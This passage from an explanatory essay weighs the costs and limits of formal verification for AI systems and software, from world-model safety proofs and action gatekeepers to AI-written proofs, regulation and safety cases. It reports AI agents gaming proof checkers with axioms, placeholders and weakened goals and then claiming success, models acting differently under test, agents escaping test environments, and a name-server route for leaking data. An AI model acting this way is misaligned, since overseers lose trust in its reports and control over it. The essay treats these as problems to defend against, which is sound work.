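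The world model doesn't have to predict exactly what a pedestrian will do. It can allow any movement up to a certain speed, and the verifier then has to show that the car is safe for all of them. The model can also be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for this. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

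(1 − ε)ⁿ

A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds. The guarantee for that period is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. A useful guarantee for a long drive therefore needs an extremely reliable model.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that nobody can build good enough models for the threats that matter most. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the tool dealt with bugs in the program and did not guarantee anything about the landing. In one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%. He adds that if proofs about physical outcomes were practical, examples should already exist, because such proofs would be so valuable.

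The proposal also covers machines that make DNA, but Dickson doubts that anyone could predict whether a new sequence is harmful. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to show all its effects. Even a perfect model would need detailed data about the body it simulates. A project at Google took years to map about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

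The proposal's supporters say that this demands too much of a model. Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that a world model must be true but need not be exact. A model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can support a proof without predicting the temperature. Martinez Suñe points out that the proposal does not require a zero failure rate, since the specification can set an acceptable probability of harm.

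Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the proposal, replied to the DNA example in a comment on Ammann's post. He suggested having a biosafety board list the permitted sequences, then proving only that the machine makes nothing else. This requirement is far easier to specify, but the board still has to judge which sequences are safe without help from the proof.

A model can also be too loose to be useful. Suppose a pedestrian might step out from behind a parked van two metres ahead of the car. With the same brakes and reaction time, the car can stop within two metres only if it is going about 10 km/h or less. If the model allows for this at every parked van, the proof is valid, but the car has to crawl down most city streets. Ruling the possibility out lets the car drive normally, but the proof then doesn't cover a real kind of accident.

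Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, thinks this dilemma is fatal. Commenting on Ammann's post, he called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible, and called the whole approach "vaporware" until someone demonstrates it. He supports using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other AI safety work. A defender replied that the proposal was less than a year old and that ARIA, a British research funding agency, was funding projects to test it, but agreed that no compelling demonstration existed yet.

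Dalrymple and colleagues answer more generally that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but writing them down doesn't make them accurate. Ammann's examples of existing or near-term uses come from aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles, where engineers know a lot about the machine and can restrict where it operates. Dickson's examples involve human bodies and minds. The evidence so far supports the proposal for well-understood machines in restricted settings, but the proposal remains speculative for systems that involve human bodies and minds.

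### Rules for actions instead of answers

A narrower approach specifies which actions a model may take but not what it should answer. Many language models now work as *agents* that can call tools such as a payment system or an email program. Omohundro describes a "gatekeeper" that stands between an AI system and the world. The AI system must supply a proof that each proposed action meets a specification, and the gatekeeper blocks the action unless it can verify the proof. For many rules, the gatekeeper can check the action against the rule directly, without a proof.

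Suppose a shop's agent can issue refunds, and the rule is that the refunds on an order never exceed the price p. The gatekeeper keeps a running total r, which starts at 0, and allows a refund of a only if

a ≥ 0 and r + a ≤ p

The gatekeeper then adds a to r. The total starts at or below p, and no permitted refund can raise it above p, so it never exceeds p. If a customer paid €80 and has received €50, the gatekeeper allows a further €30 but blocks €40. This limit holds whatever the model's weights are, even if a customer has tricked the model, much as the clamp on a steering angle works with any network.

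The proof assumes that every refund passes through the gatekeeper and that the gatekeeper finishes one request before starting the next. If two requests for €30 arrive together and the gatekeeper checks both against the old total of €50, the shop could pay out €110. Engineers can specify and verify both conditions with the methods they use for other software. Dolcetti and colleagues warn that the connections between models and tools create new points of attack, so a team has to examine those connections as well as the models and tools themselves.

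Some rules have to take earlier actions into account. Reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be acceptable, but sending an email after reading the file could leak its contents. A gatekeeper could block all outside email once the agent has read anything confidential. This rule is easy to specify and stops leaks by email, but it also blocks harmless messages. Under a more permissive rule, the gatekeeper would have to determine whether the email reveals anything from the file, which again means judging the content of text.

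Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks apply formal rules to text. A customer supplies a written policy, which the service turns into logical rules, and it then checks a chatbot's answers against them. Suppose a company offers a benefit only to staff who have worked there for more than 12 months:

eligible ⇔ months > 12

If a chatbot tells an employee that ten months is enough, the service can translate the answer into "months = 10" and "eligible = true". A solver can then prove that these values contradict the rule.

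The proof begins only after the policy has been translated from ordinary language into formal rules. If the policy doesn't count unpaid leave and the translation omits this, the solver can reach a wrong conclusion even though its logic is correct. The accuracy claimed for such a service therefore depends heavily on how well it translates and on which policies and questions the tester chose. The rules also don't cover anything the policy leaves out, such as whether an answer is kind or gives good career advice.

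### Evaluations as a substitute

For everything else, developers mostly rely on evaluations, which measure a model's behaviour on a sample of tasks or prompts. People or another model judge each answer, and their judgements take the place of a specification, so developers can test for harmful advice without defining it. Evaluations can also cover tone, helpfulness and other qualities that no one has managed to formalise.

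The result applies only to situations like those in the sample. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without human intervention, and conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That is somewhat generous, because a car that fails on average twice in a million miles would complete the test without a failure about 14% of the time. Conditions may also change, for example if other drivers get used to driverless cars and become more aggressive around them.

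Combining independent systems can strengthen the evidence. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in a million. But if bad weather affects both sensors, their errors are no longer independent, and they could miss the same pedestrian much more often. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal this.

Evaluations are weakest when someone is deliberately looking for failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways round its safety measures within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues also worry that a model could detect when it is being tested and behave differently. More samples from the same test would not expose this. A proof about the shop's gatekeeper has neither weakness, because it covers every request the agent could make.

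Teams can also use evaluations to discover what to specify. If testers find that the shop's agent sometimes pays the same refund twice, engineers can add the rule about the running total. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to generate cases in which two proposed specifications conflict, so that people can decide which one they meant. But if testers complain that the agent was rude, there may be no rule to write, and the team has to keep sampling its answers.

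## Do proofs written by AI remove the obstacle of cost?

Even when engineers can state a requirement precisely, someone has to prove that the code meets it. Proving this for the seL4 kernel took half a person-day per line of code. Kleppmann based his December 2025 prediction on the expectation that AI would do most of this work.

Kleppmann's "wild guess" is that a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs. AI models had begun to write them too, and although an expert still had to guide the work, he expected full automation within a few years. Models sometimes make things up, but this does little harm here because a small checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. AI also produces more and more code, which people must either review or find another way to trust. He argues that if AI-written code came with a proof, programmers could ignore the code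 just as they ignore a compiler's output, the comparison Maurer made in 1979. He suspects that culture will then limit adoption, because engineers will need time to realise that formal methods have become practical.

### Large proofs in a few weeks

By late 2026 several groups had used AI to verify software that people rely on. The largest of these proofs, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2026, concerns libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same protocol. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, DeepMind's system of AI agents, AlphaProof Code, first defined in Lean what each processor instruction does to memory and registers. It then produced about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the protocol and 5.3 million lines connecting the protocol to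 the compiled program. Because the proof covers the compiled program, it removes the need to trust the compiler, which was one of Fetzer's concerns about program proof.

ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks and that human experts reviewed every specification. The agents marked about 1% of the code for people to examine again, which is still 65,000 lines if it means 1% of all the Lean code. The researchers also put two bugs that Signal had already fixed back into a copy of the code, and the system proved both faulty versions insecure. This small mutation test shows that the specifications rule out at least these two bugs.

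Google DeepMind's project to formally verify part of the Signal protocol found no new vulnerabilities. The Indian Express reports that it covered only parts of the protocol and drew on Signal's own earlier verification work. Google has not disclosed the cost, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. Many AI agents can work at once, so the four weeks of work could have been cheap or very expensive.

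In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Microsoft researchers Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) give a price for verifying parts of SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. A tool called Aeneas translates the library's Rust code into Lean, and AI agents then prove that the translation does what the published standard requires.

One function, simplified from SymCrypt's code for exchanging keys, has to return the remainder when x is divided by 3,329, for any x below 6,658. Division is slow, so the code multiplies x by 1,290,168 and drops the last 32 binary digits, which amounts to dividing by 2³² and rounding down. For x = 4,000, this gives

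4,000 × 1,290,168 / 2³² ≈ 1.2, which rounds down to 1

The code then subtracts 1 × 3,329 from 4,000 and returns 671. The theorem states that the function returns the correct remainder for every allowed x and that no step produces a number too large or too small for the machine. Lean proves this theorem automatically. The agents wrote about 125,000 lines of proof for the harder theorems, covering about 16,700 lines of Rust in total.

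Ho and colleagues estimate that verification costs "a few dollars per line of Rust code" on average, with wide variation. Early in the project, they needed about six months to verify one part of an algorithm. By September 2026, an agent could formalise, write and verify another whole algorithm in about a week, and people then reviewed the result for a few days. They don't calculate a productivity gain, because their tools improved along with the models.

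The first version of CompCert, a formally verified C compiler that Airbus uses, took about three person-years to build and prove in Rocq, another proof assistant. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one expert, working with many AI agents in parallel, moved the core of a much larger recent version to Lean in about six weeks. The agents proved all 4,908 statements on the project's list. The expert intervened 1,071 times, mostly to organise the work, and gave technical direction only three times. But the agents were following a finished proof, which is easier than inventing one.

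The largest saving is for curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that Signal uses. Its developers say that three people spent five months verifying it. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that an AI system called CryptoProver constructed a new proof in 11.4 hours for $466.99. At $200,000 per person-year, the developers' 15 person-months would cost $250,000, over 500 times as much. However, CryptoProver started with a specification of each public function and a trusted library of facts about the arithmetic. A fair comparison would include the cost of writing and reviewing these.

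### Where the agents still fail

These accounts describe only successes, but benchmarks also include failures. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 software projects, each with several modules and a fixed set of specifications. For example, one specification for a banking program requires a new account to have a balance of zero. The agents had to write the code and prove that it met every specification. The best system fully solved 27 projects, and ten were not fully solved by any system tested.

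Agents do much better on single algorithms. *MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that solved 76 of the 77 tasks in AlgoVeri, a benchmark of single algorithms. In Vero, the hardest specifications described properties that depended on several modules at once. The agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of building up the shared intermediate results they needed.

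Code for real machines also raises problems that textbook algorithms avoid. Suppose a program averages 200 and 100 by adding them and dividing by 2. The answer, 150, fits in an 8-bit number, which can hold values up to 255, but the intermediate sum of 300 does not. A proof has to rule out every such overflow. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover built at Amazon that settled all 189 tasks in an older benchmark. Given half an hour for each of 2,000 statements about Rust programs, it proved 1,054. Some of the others may have been false, since an AI agent had written the statements.

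These success rates may soon be out of date. On seven difficult SymCrypt proofs, Ho and colleagues found Claude Opus 5 about 2.8 times as fast as Opus 4.8 and 2.5 times cheaper. It was also the only one of three models to complete each proof in a single session.

### A new price for the same component

At $4 a line, the proof for the 10,000-line component from the seL4 calculation costs $40,000. This seems to cover only the bill for the models, so people's time is extra. The component is as large as five or six of SymCrypt's verified algorithms, which average about 1,800 lines. At four days of expert review for each algorithm, the review takes about 22 days and costs another $20,000.

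| | By hand, at seL4's rate | By AI, at SymCrypt's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $4.5 million | $60,000 |
| Average loss per error at which the proof breaks even, with 10 to 100 errors | $45,000 to $450,000 | $600 to $6,000 |
| The same, if the producer bears a tenth of the losses | $450,000 to $4.5 million | $6,000 to $60,000 |

The AI proof's price is about 1/75 of the hand proof's. Even without the research and tools that later projects could reuse, the hand proof would cost about $2.6 million, over 40 times as much as the AI proof. The comparison is rough, because a kernel and a cryptographic algorithm pose different problems, and the AI figure leaves out the years that researchers spent on Aeneas. SymCrypt's team could also work from published standards. If an expert had to spend a year writing a specification for the component, the AI total would rise to $260,000, about a seventeenth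 of the hand proof's full cost.

But AI also makes testing cheaper, which leaves fewer errors for a proof to find. Verification exposed a bug in SymCrypt's SHA-3 code, which could return wrong bytes when a program asked for output in several pieces. SymCrypt's engineers found the same bug independently by comparing the outputs of different implementations. The proof also exposed an incorrect runtime check, which an outside audit found too.

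A third bug was in code for FrodoKEM, another method of exchanging keys. One function compares two lists of 16-bit numbers and should return 255 if they match and 0 if they don't. It combines all the differences into a single number d between 0 and 65,535, which is 0 only when the lists match. It then subtracts 1, drops some of the final binary digits, and returns the last eight of those that remain. The code dropped 8 digits when it should have dropped 16:

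- If d = 3, subtracting 1 gives 2, and dropping eight digits leaves 0, which is correct.
- If d = 65,535, subtracting 1 gives 65,534, and dropping eight digits leaves 255, so the function reports that two different lists match.

A unit test that changed one number slightly could easily pass despite the bug. The proof correctly failed, but a property-based test on random lists would almost certainly have caught the bug too.

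If cheap AI-written tests first remove nine-tenths of the component's errors, only 1 to 10 remain for the proof to find. The producer then gains from the proof only if each remaining error would cost society, on average, more than $60,000 to $600,000, depending on how many remain. A serious flaw in an encryption library can easily cost that much, but a typical error in an office program doesn't. AI has therefore made proofs affordable for far more software, though they still aren't worthwhile for every program.

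### Who reads the specification?

When proofs become easy to produce, specifications take up most of the work. Tom's Hardware quotes the DeepMind researchers as saying that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". Kleppmann expected this, but it suggests that a shortage of good specifications will limit teams before culture does.

People also have to trust whatever a proof assumes. The table shows how much each project assumes, and the figure for Signal comes from Libnanews' *Signal*.

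| Project | What the proof establishes | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signal's library | The compiled program protects messages, including after certain break-ins | About 26,000 lines of specification and machine description, and the low-level cryptography |
| SymCrypt | The Rust code does what each standard requires and doesn't crash | The Lean version of each standard, the Rust compiler, Aeneas, and descriptions of special processor instructions |
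| CompCert in Lean | The assembly code behaves as the C program allows | The definitions of C and assembly, the tools that run before and after the proved part, and Lean's own compiler |
| curve25519-dalek | The portable version computes the right results | The specifications of its public functions and the library of arithmetic facts |

Ho and colleagues have a good method for reducing how much experts must review. They copy each standard into Lean almost line by line, with the same loops and symbols, so that a reviewer can easily compare the two. They run the Lean version on the standard's official test cases, and also prove properties that should hold, such as that decryption reverses encryption. The core of the specifications is about 2,800 lines long, roughly a sixth the length of the Rust code. Experts have to read those lines and the main theorems, but not the proofs.

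Mistakes still get through in other projects. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a language designed for proof. One program derived its keys in a transposed form but passed every proof obligation. Another, an encoder, was correct for only one of the settings it was meant to support.

*Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026) gives an example of a faulty AI-generated definition that reviewers caught. In quantum key distribution, two people, Alice and Bob, try to establish a shared secret key. The definition computed the key from Alice's and Bob's data combined, although neither had access to both. It would be easy to prove from this definition that they end up with the same key, but the proof would describe a protocol that nobody could carry out.

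AI can help find some of these errors. In Vero, an agent can submit a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy, and these proofs exposed several mistakes that human reviewers had missed. The method finds contradictions, but it can't detect a missing requirement, such as the one omitted from the first specification of clamp.

A correct specification may also leave out a threat. SymCrypt's proofs don't cover attacks that work out a secret key from how long a calculation takes, so its engineers test the compiled program for those separately. Tom's Hardware points out that the Signal proof probably wouldn't detect malicious code added elsewhere in the app to copy messages. A company that advertises such software as "proved secure" could mislead its customers much as VIPER's promoters did.

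### Passing the check without proving the point

Kleppmann is right that an invalid proof has almost no chance of getting past a proof checker. But an agent that can edit the files may change what it has to prove. If its task is to prove that clamp never returns more than hi, it could add that claim as an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. It could also restrict the theorem to cases where lo equals hi, or leave the word "sorry", which Lean allows as a placeholder for a missing proof. Ho and colleagues report that models still try to "cheat" with unsound assumptions and weakened goals. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes an agent that got around a weak check and reported success.

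The errors can be accidental. When agents translated CompCert's theorems into Lean, they reduced 1,091 of them to "True", which is trivial to prove, and the project still compiled. Wang and colleagues found the problem because they had other agents compare every statement with the original before anyone tried to prove it. If they had waited, agents would have built thousands of proofs on these empty statements.

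Fairly simple rules prevent most of these tricks. Ganguly and colleagues have a separate agent write each theorem, freeze it before the prover starts, and reject any proof that contains "sorry" or an axiom that isn't on an approved list. At Microsoft, agents can't alter the code, the specifications or the axioms during the proof stage without a person's approval. Vero's graders also look for a subtler trick, in which the proof is about one version of a function but the computer runs another. A team can set up such rules once and apply them to every later proof, but it must do so before relying on an agent's report of success.

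### Repairing a proof after a change

De Millo and his colleagues doubted that a proof would carry over to a program that differed by one line. According to Ho and colleagues, AI agents now do most of the tedious work of updating SymCrypt's proofs when the code or the tools change. The proofs sit in a separate folder, so the Rust code stays almost free of annotations. This matters because engineers have often been reluctant to adopt verified libraries with tool-generated code, which they feared they couldn't maintain.

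CompCert provides a harder test. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of working time to make programs compiled by the Lean version run faster, while preserving the main theorem. The agent completed 106 modified compilers with all their proofs, about one every 14 minutes. Test programs compiled with the best one took 11.7% less time to run than those compiled with the original CompCert. The same model produced only 40 modified compilers from the Rocq version, and the best reduced running time by 2.3%. One attempt with each version isn't enough to explain the difference, and the two versions didn't start out equally fast. But in both cases an agent repeatedly changed a complex program and repaired its proof.

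The theorem stayed the same throughout. If the requirements change, someone has to write and review a new specification, and having AI write the proofs doesn't shorten that step. Agents also handle some changes badly. On Vero's harder projects, they sometimes rewrote one part of a program and broke the proofs of another part.

### What carries over to machine learning

Cryptography suits this kind of work unusually well. Standards bodies define each algorithm in detail, publish test cases and rarely change it. Some machine learning code has an equally clear specification, such as the code that loads a saved training run or puts text into a model's official format. Plumbline found 32 silent errors, 21 of them in formatting text, converting weight files or resuming saved runs. Most errors of these kinds are failures to copy or arrange data correctly, and agents have proved this sort of correctness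 for cryptographic code.

The arithmetic is a bigger difference. SymCrypt's key-exchange code works with whole numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by 3,329, so the order of addition never matters. Floating-point sums do depend on the order, so a useful theorem usually has to say how far the result can be from the exact answer. If a program adds n numbers one at a time, a standard bound on the total rounding error is

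(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

where u is the largest relative error of a single addition. With 32-bit numbers, u is about 0.00000006, and the error in a sum of 10,000 positive numbers is at most 0.06%. In the 16-bit format bf16, u is 1/256, and the bound is 39 times the sum itself. Actual errors are usually much smaller, but a proof has to cover the worst case. Programs often add in 32-bit numbers for this reason, even when they store the weights in 16 bits.

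Provers have had less practice with floating-point problems. Only a few of the programs that Ganguly and colleagues collected use floating-point arithmetic. When they check that the Lean translation of such a program behaves like the Rust original, they accept outputs that agree within a tolerance. Floating point didn't stop Wang and colleagues, but they treated it as one of five risky areas in CompCert and had agents test solutions before the main work began.

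The tools also don't suit the languages and hardware that machine learning teams use. Aeneas can't translate code in which several parts run at once, and a typical training program is written in Python and runs thousands of operations in parallel on GPUs. A team could follow DeepMind and verify the compiled program, whatever language it came from, but someone would first have to describe the GPU's instructions in Lean. Ho and colleagues did this for 133 special operations on ordinary processors and compared many of their descriptions with real hardware. Describing a GPU this way would be a large job, though many teams could share the result.

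At $4 a line, frequent changes to training code would no longer make proof unaffordable. A team that rewrites 500 lines a week and proves them again from scratch would spend $2,000, about half an engineer's weekly cost at the rate used above. To get that price, the team would need tools as good as SymCrypt's, which don't yet exist for training code. It would also need to know what the new code should do, and with experimental training methods it often doesn't.

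AI-written proofs do not make a trained network much easier to verify. Human labour was the main cost of the seL4 proof, but network verifiers already run automatically, and most of their cost is computing time. AI can help people build better verifiers, as Vibecheck showed, but a large network still has far too many cases to check. Cheaper proofs also do not supply the missing formal specifications of terms such as "harmful advice" or "pedestrian". A team might spend a few thousand dollars to prove that its 1,000-line loading program restores every weight exactly, but it would still have to run evaluations to find out how the model behaves.

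## Who would require or pay for verified machine learning?

Even if proofs are cheap, developers will produce them only if someone wants them. Airbus and Intel used proof because it replaced tests they would otherwise have paid for, and RATP asked its suppliers for it. A regulator, customer or insurer might ask the same of a machine learning team. In late 2026, though, the main rules for machine learning in Europe and the United States mostly called for tests and documents. An international standard explains how to prove properties of a neural network, but it is voluntary.

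### A standard for proofs

In 2023, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, which describes three steps for checking a neural network. An engineer defines the network as a mathematical function, states a requirement, and runs a tool that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. ISO calls formal methods "complementary" to other methods. A company can demonstrate robustness with statistics but needs formal analysis to prove it.

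The standard requires any claim that a network's output stays stable to specify which inputs it covers, which outputs it allows and what property should hold. Two networks are comparable only if they do the same task and the claims cover the same inputs and property. Suppose one supplier proves that its classifier still recognises 80% of a set of cars after any rotation of up to 5 degrees, and another reports 90% for rotations of up to 3 degrees. A buyer can't conclude that the second network is more stable, because smaller rotations are easier to handle.

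The standard gives 5 degrees as an example, not a requirement, so a developer could follow the method and prove stability only for rotations of up to a hundredth of a degree. ISO is also optimistic about what the tools can do. It admits that formal methods can have trouble with large networks but calls them applicable to "all types of neural networks". The largest network in the verification competition is thousands of times smaller than a leading language model.

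Denmark, Britain and India have national standards that match ISO's, according to a sales listing for it. Companies don't have to report whether they follow the ISO standard, so it's hard to tell how many do.

### What aviation regulators accept

Aviation regulators already accept proofs of ordinary software. Their usual way of judging tests, which is to measure how much of the code the tests have run, doesn't work for neural networks. Every input passes through every neuron, so a single test can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Regulators therefore need another kind of evidence, and proof is one candidate.

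In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) finished a project on formal methods with Collins Aerospace, an American maker of aircraft equipment. The project used a neural network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last, which helps engineers plan maintenance on the ground. EASA reports that formal methods could help meet several of its certification objectives, but that the tools needed further development to handle larger networks. Collins also had a commercial interest in the result. Slides from Collins Aerospace (2023) say the project positioned the company as a "tech leader in the area".

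EASA then used the findings in a larger research project, whose test cases included ACAS Xu. But when Bezzecchi and his co-authors compared the European and American approaches, formal methods for neural networks were still "being explored" as acceptable evidence. An applicant could submit a proof but couldn't count on it replacing any tests.

One of EASA's objectives is to set a limit on how badly a network can do on inputs it hasn't seen. Companies usually estimate this limit statistically. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* describes work at Collins toward a mathematical guarantee instead.

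A simple case shows how such a guarantee can work. Suppose a network estimates a bearing's remaining life from one sensor reading between 0 and 1. Engineers test it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and it's never wrong by more than 2 hours. A verifier proves that the network's estimate changes by at most 30 hours per unit of the reading. The engineers also know from physics that the true life changes by at most 20 hours per unit. No reading is more than 0.05 from a tested one, so the error for any reading is at most

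2 + (30 + 20) × 0.05 = 4.5 hours

This limit holds for every reading, whereas a statistical limit holds only with a stated confidence. But the engineers have to know something about the right answer between the tested points, which is a partial specification. The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Five sensors at the same spacing need 11⁵ = 161,051 tests, and even a small image has thousands of pixels, which makes testing at this spacing impossible.

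### A joint standard, still in draft

European and American engineers are writing a common standard for machine learning in aviation, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Their committee, run by SAE International and EUROCAE, began work in 2019. The first ballot on a draft closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments, according to the two organisations' slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). They planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Supporting documents, including worked examples, should follow in mid-2027.

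The first edition covers only networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and don't change afterwards. It mainly requires a controlled development process, with evidence about the data, the training and the network's performance.

The new standard also leaves out the most critical functions. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. The standard excludes levels A and B, and EASA won't accept machine learning at those levels for now either. This caution is sensible, but it weakens the financial case for proof. The rules for ordinary software require the most laborious tests at level A, so replacing tests with a proof saves the most money there and less at levels C and D, where there is less testing to replace.

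The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has instead approved an early application as an individual case. Collins wanted to use a small network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, in place of an algorithm that needed more computation. It chose a level D function in which the pilot makes the decision. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its training data and process, and test results, and the two agreed on how this evidence would satisfy the rules. As with ACAS Xu, the team could compare the network with an existing algorithm.

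The FAA worries that the joint standard says too much about the development process and too little about the finished network. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six things it wants to know about a network. A verifier could help with two of them, behaviour and sensitivity:

| What the FAA wants to know | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|
| How closely do outputs match the expected ones in the data? | Running the network on the data |
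| How does the network behave inside and outside its intended conditions? | Tests, or a proof that outputs stay within limits |
| How large will its errors be in use? | A statistical estimate |
| How reliable is the calculated output? | A statistical estimate |
| How much does the output change if the input changes slightly? | Tests, or a proved upper limit |
| Do the data cover all valid inputs? | An examination of the data |

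The FAA's focus on the finished network may therefore suit proof better than a process standard does. So far, though, the agreed evidence for the altitude network has been tests and documents.

AI-written proofs may be easier to introduce into aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI tool a company uses in its own work may not need formal approval if something else fully and independently verifies its output. A proof checker does this for an AI system that writes proofs. If regulators adopt this principle, an aircraft manufacturer could use an AI system to prove ordinary flight software correct without first showing that the system is reliable. The manufacturer would still have to justify its trust in the checker and the specification.

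### Laws that ask for tests and documents

The EU AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. This requirement will apply from December 2027 to systems in listed uses, such as screening job applicants and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. Developers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions. They must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance, but the Act doesn't require a formal proof.

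A credit-scoring network is a good candidate for proof because its inputs have clear meanings. A bank might require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score if everything else stays the same. A verifier could try to prove this for all permitted applications, or the bank could test it on 100,000 pairs of applications. The bank could use either result to support a claim of robustness. But it has to test its system anyway, so the proof adds cost unless it replaces some of those tests.

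The details will depend partly on *harmonised standards*. A system that meets one is legally presumed to comply. The European committee that drafts them also worked with ISO on the standard for formal methods. It could therefore accept proof as one way to establish robustness, although that work doesn't commit it to doing so.

Aviation will get its own version of these duties. In November 2025, EASA opened three months of public comment on detailed specifications it had proposed in response to the Act's section on high-risk systems. In June 2026 it released draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 sets out how to argue that an AI component is safe enough, using evidence from design, data and testing.

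Rules for the largest general-purpose models mainly concern how the developer manages risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for such models. It describes how OpenAI assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and draws on management standards such as ISO 42001. These standards cover matters such as who is responsible for a decision and what records the company keeps, so a company can meet them without formally verifying any code.

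Outside audits could make proofs more attractive. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three developers' policies and found that all three relied on evaluations and included an intention to explore oversight, for example by third parties. Auditing an evaluation is laborious because the auditor needs access to the model and has to decide whether the questions and grading were fair. With a proof, the auditor can rerun the proof checker without trusting the company that wrote the proof, and most of the work is reading the specification. But if the law requires only that the developer follow its own published policy, the auditor has no reason to ask for a proof.

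### Where proof fits in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries and discusses its use for the most advanced AI systems. A safety case can combine proofs, tests, inspections and expert judgement, so a developer can use proofs for requirements that are precisely stated and other evidence for the rest.

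*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. It counts training as part of development, so a developer might have to make its case before a training run starts. Nobody can verify the trained network at that point because it doesn't exist yet, but the developer can already prove properties of the training code and the computers that will contain the model.

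Suppose a developer claims that an AI agent can't send data out of its test environment. The developer thinks there are three ways this could happen and estimates the chance of each during one series of tests:

- a mistake in the network rules: 3%
- a flaw in the software that isolates the agent: 1%
- a member of staff opening a connection: 1%

The chance that at least one occurs is at most the sum, 5%. A proof that rules out the first would lower this limit to 2%, while a much more expensive proof of the isolation software would lower it only from 5% to 4%. The developer should therefore start with the network rules, though no proof will remove the risk from staff. These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate, but the calculation shows why even a perfect proof may add little to a safety case if it doesn't cover the main danger.

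Developers have used similar arguments for risks from the model itself. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's commitment to produce an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that contained this commitment. Such a case has to rely mostly on evaluations, because nobody has a formal definition of a misaligned goal.

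In 2026, AI agents escaped the environments in which developers were testing them. This could have led developers to pay for proof, as Intel's management did to prevent a repeat of its division bug. No developer appears to have published a proof of its test infrastructure in response, though some may have done such work privately, since companies have good reasons not to describe their defences.

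The requirement is also harder to write correctly than it seems. A team might prove that its test machines can connect only to the company's own name server, the computer that looks up internet addresses. But a name server forwards unfamiliar requests to outside servers. If an agent looks up the address "secret123.example.com", whoever runs example.com receives the text "secret123". Data can get out this way even though the proof is valid, because the specification covers only direct connections. Engineers could extend the proof to cover this route once they had thought of it.

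### Liability and insurance

Liability makes producers pay for more of the harm their errors cause. If a producer bears a tenth of the losses, proving a 10,000-line component at the price estimated for AI-written proofs pays off for the producer when the average error costs society at least $6,000 to $60,000. If courts or contracts raised the producer's share to half, that threshold would fall to $1,200 to $12,000.

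The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets people claim for injury or property damage without showing that the producer was careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses, which are the usual result of a bug in office software. A proof could help a producer show that its code met a stated requirement, but a claimant could reply that the requirement was wrong.

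An insurer could charge a company less if its software is formally verified. Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of a software failure that costs $5 million, so its expected loss is $100,000 a year. If a $60,000 proof halves that chance, the insurer can lower the premium by up to $50,000 a year without losing money. With the full discount, the company recovers the cost of the proof in just over a year.

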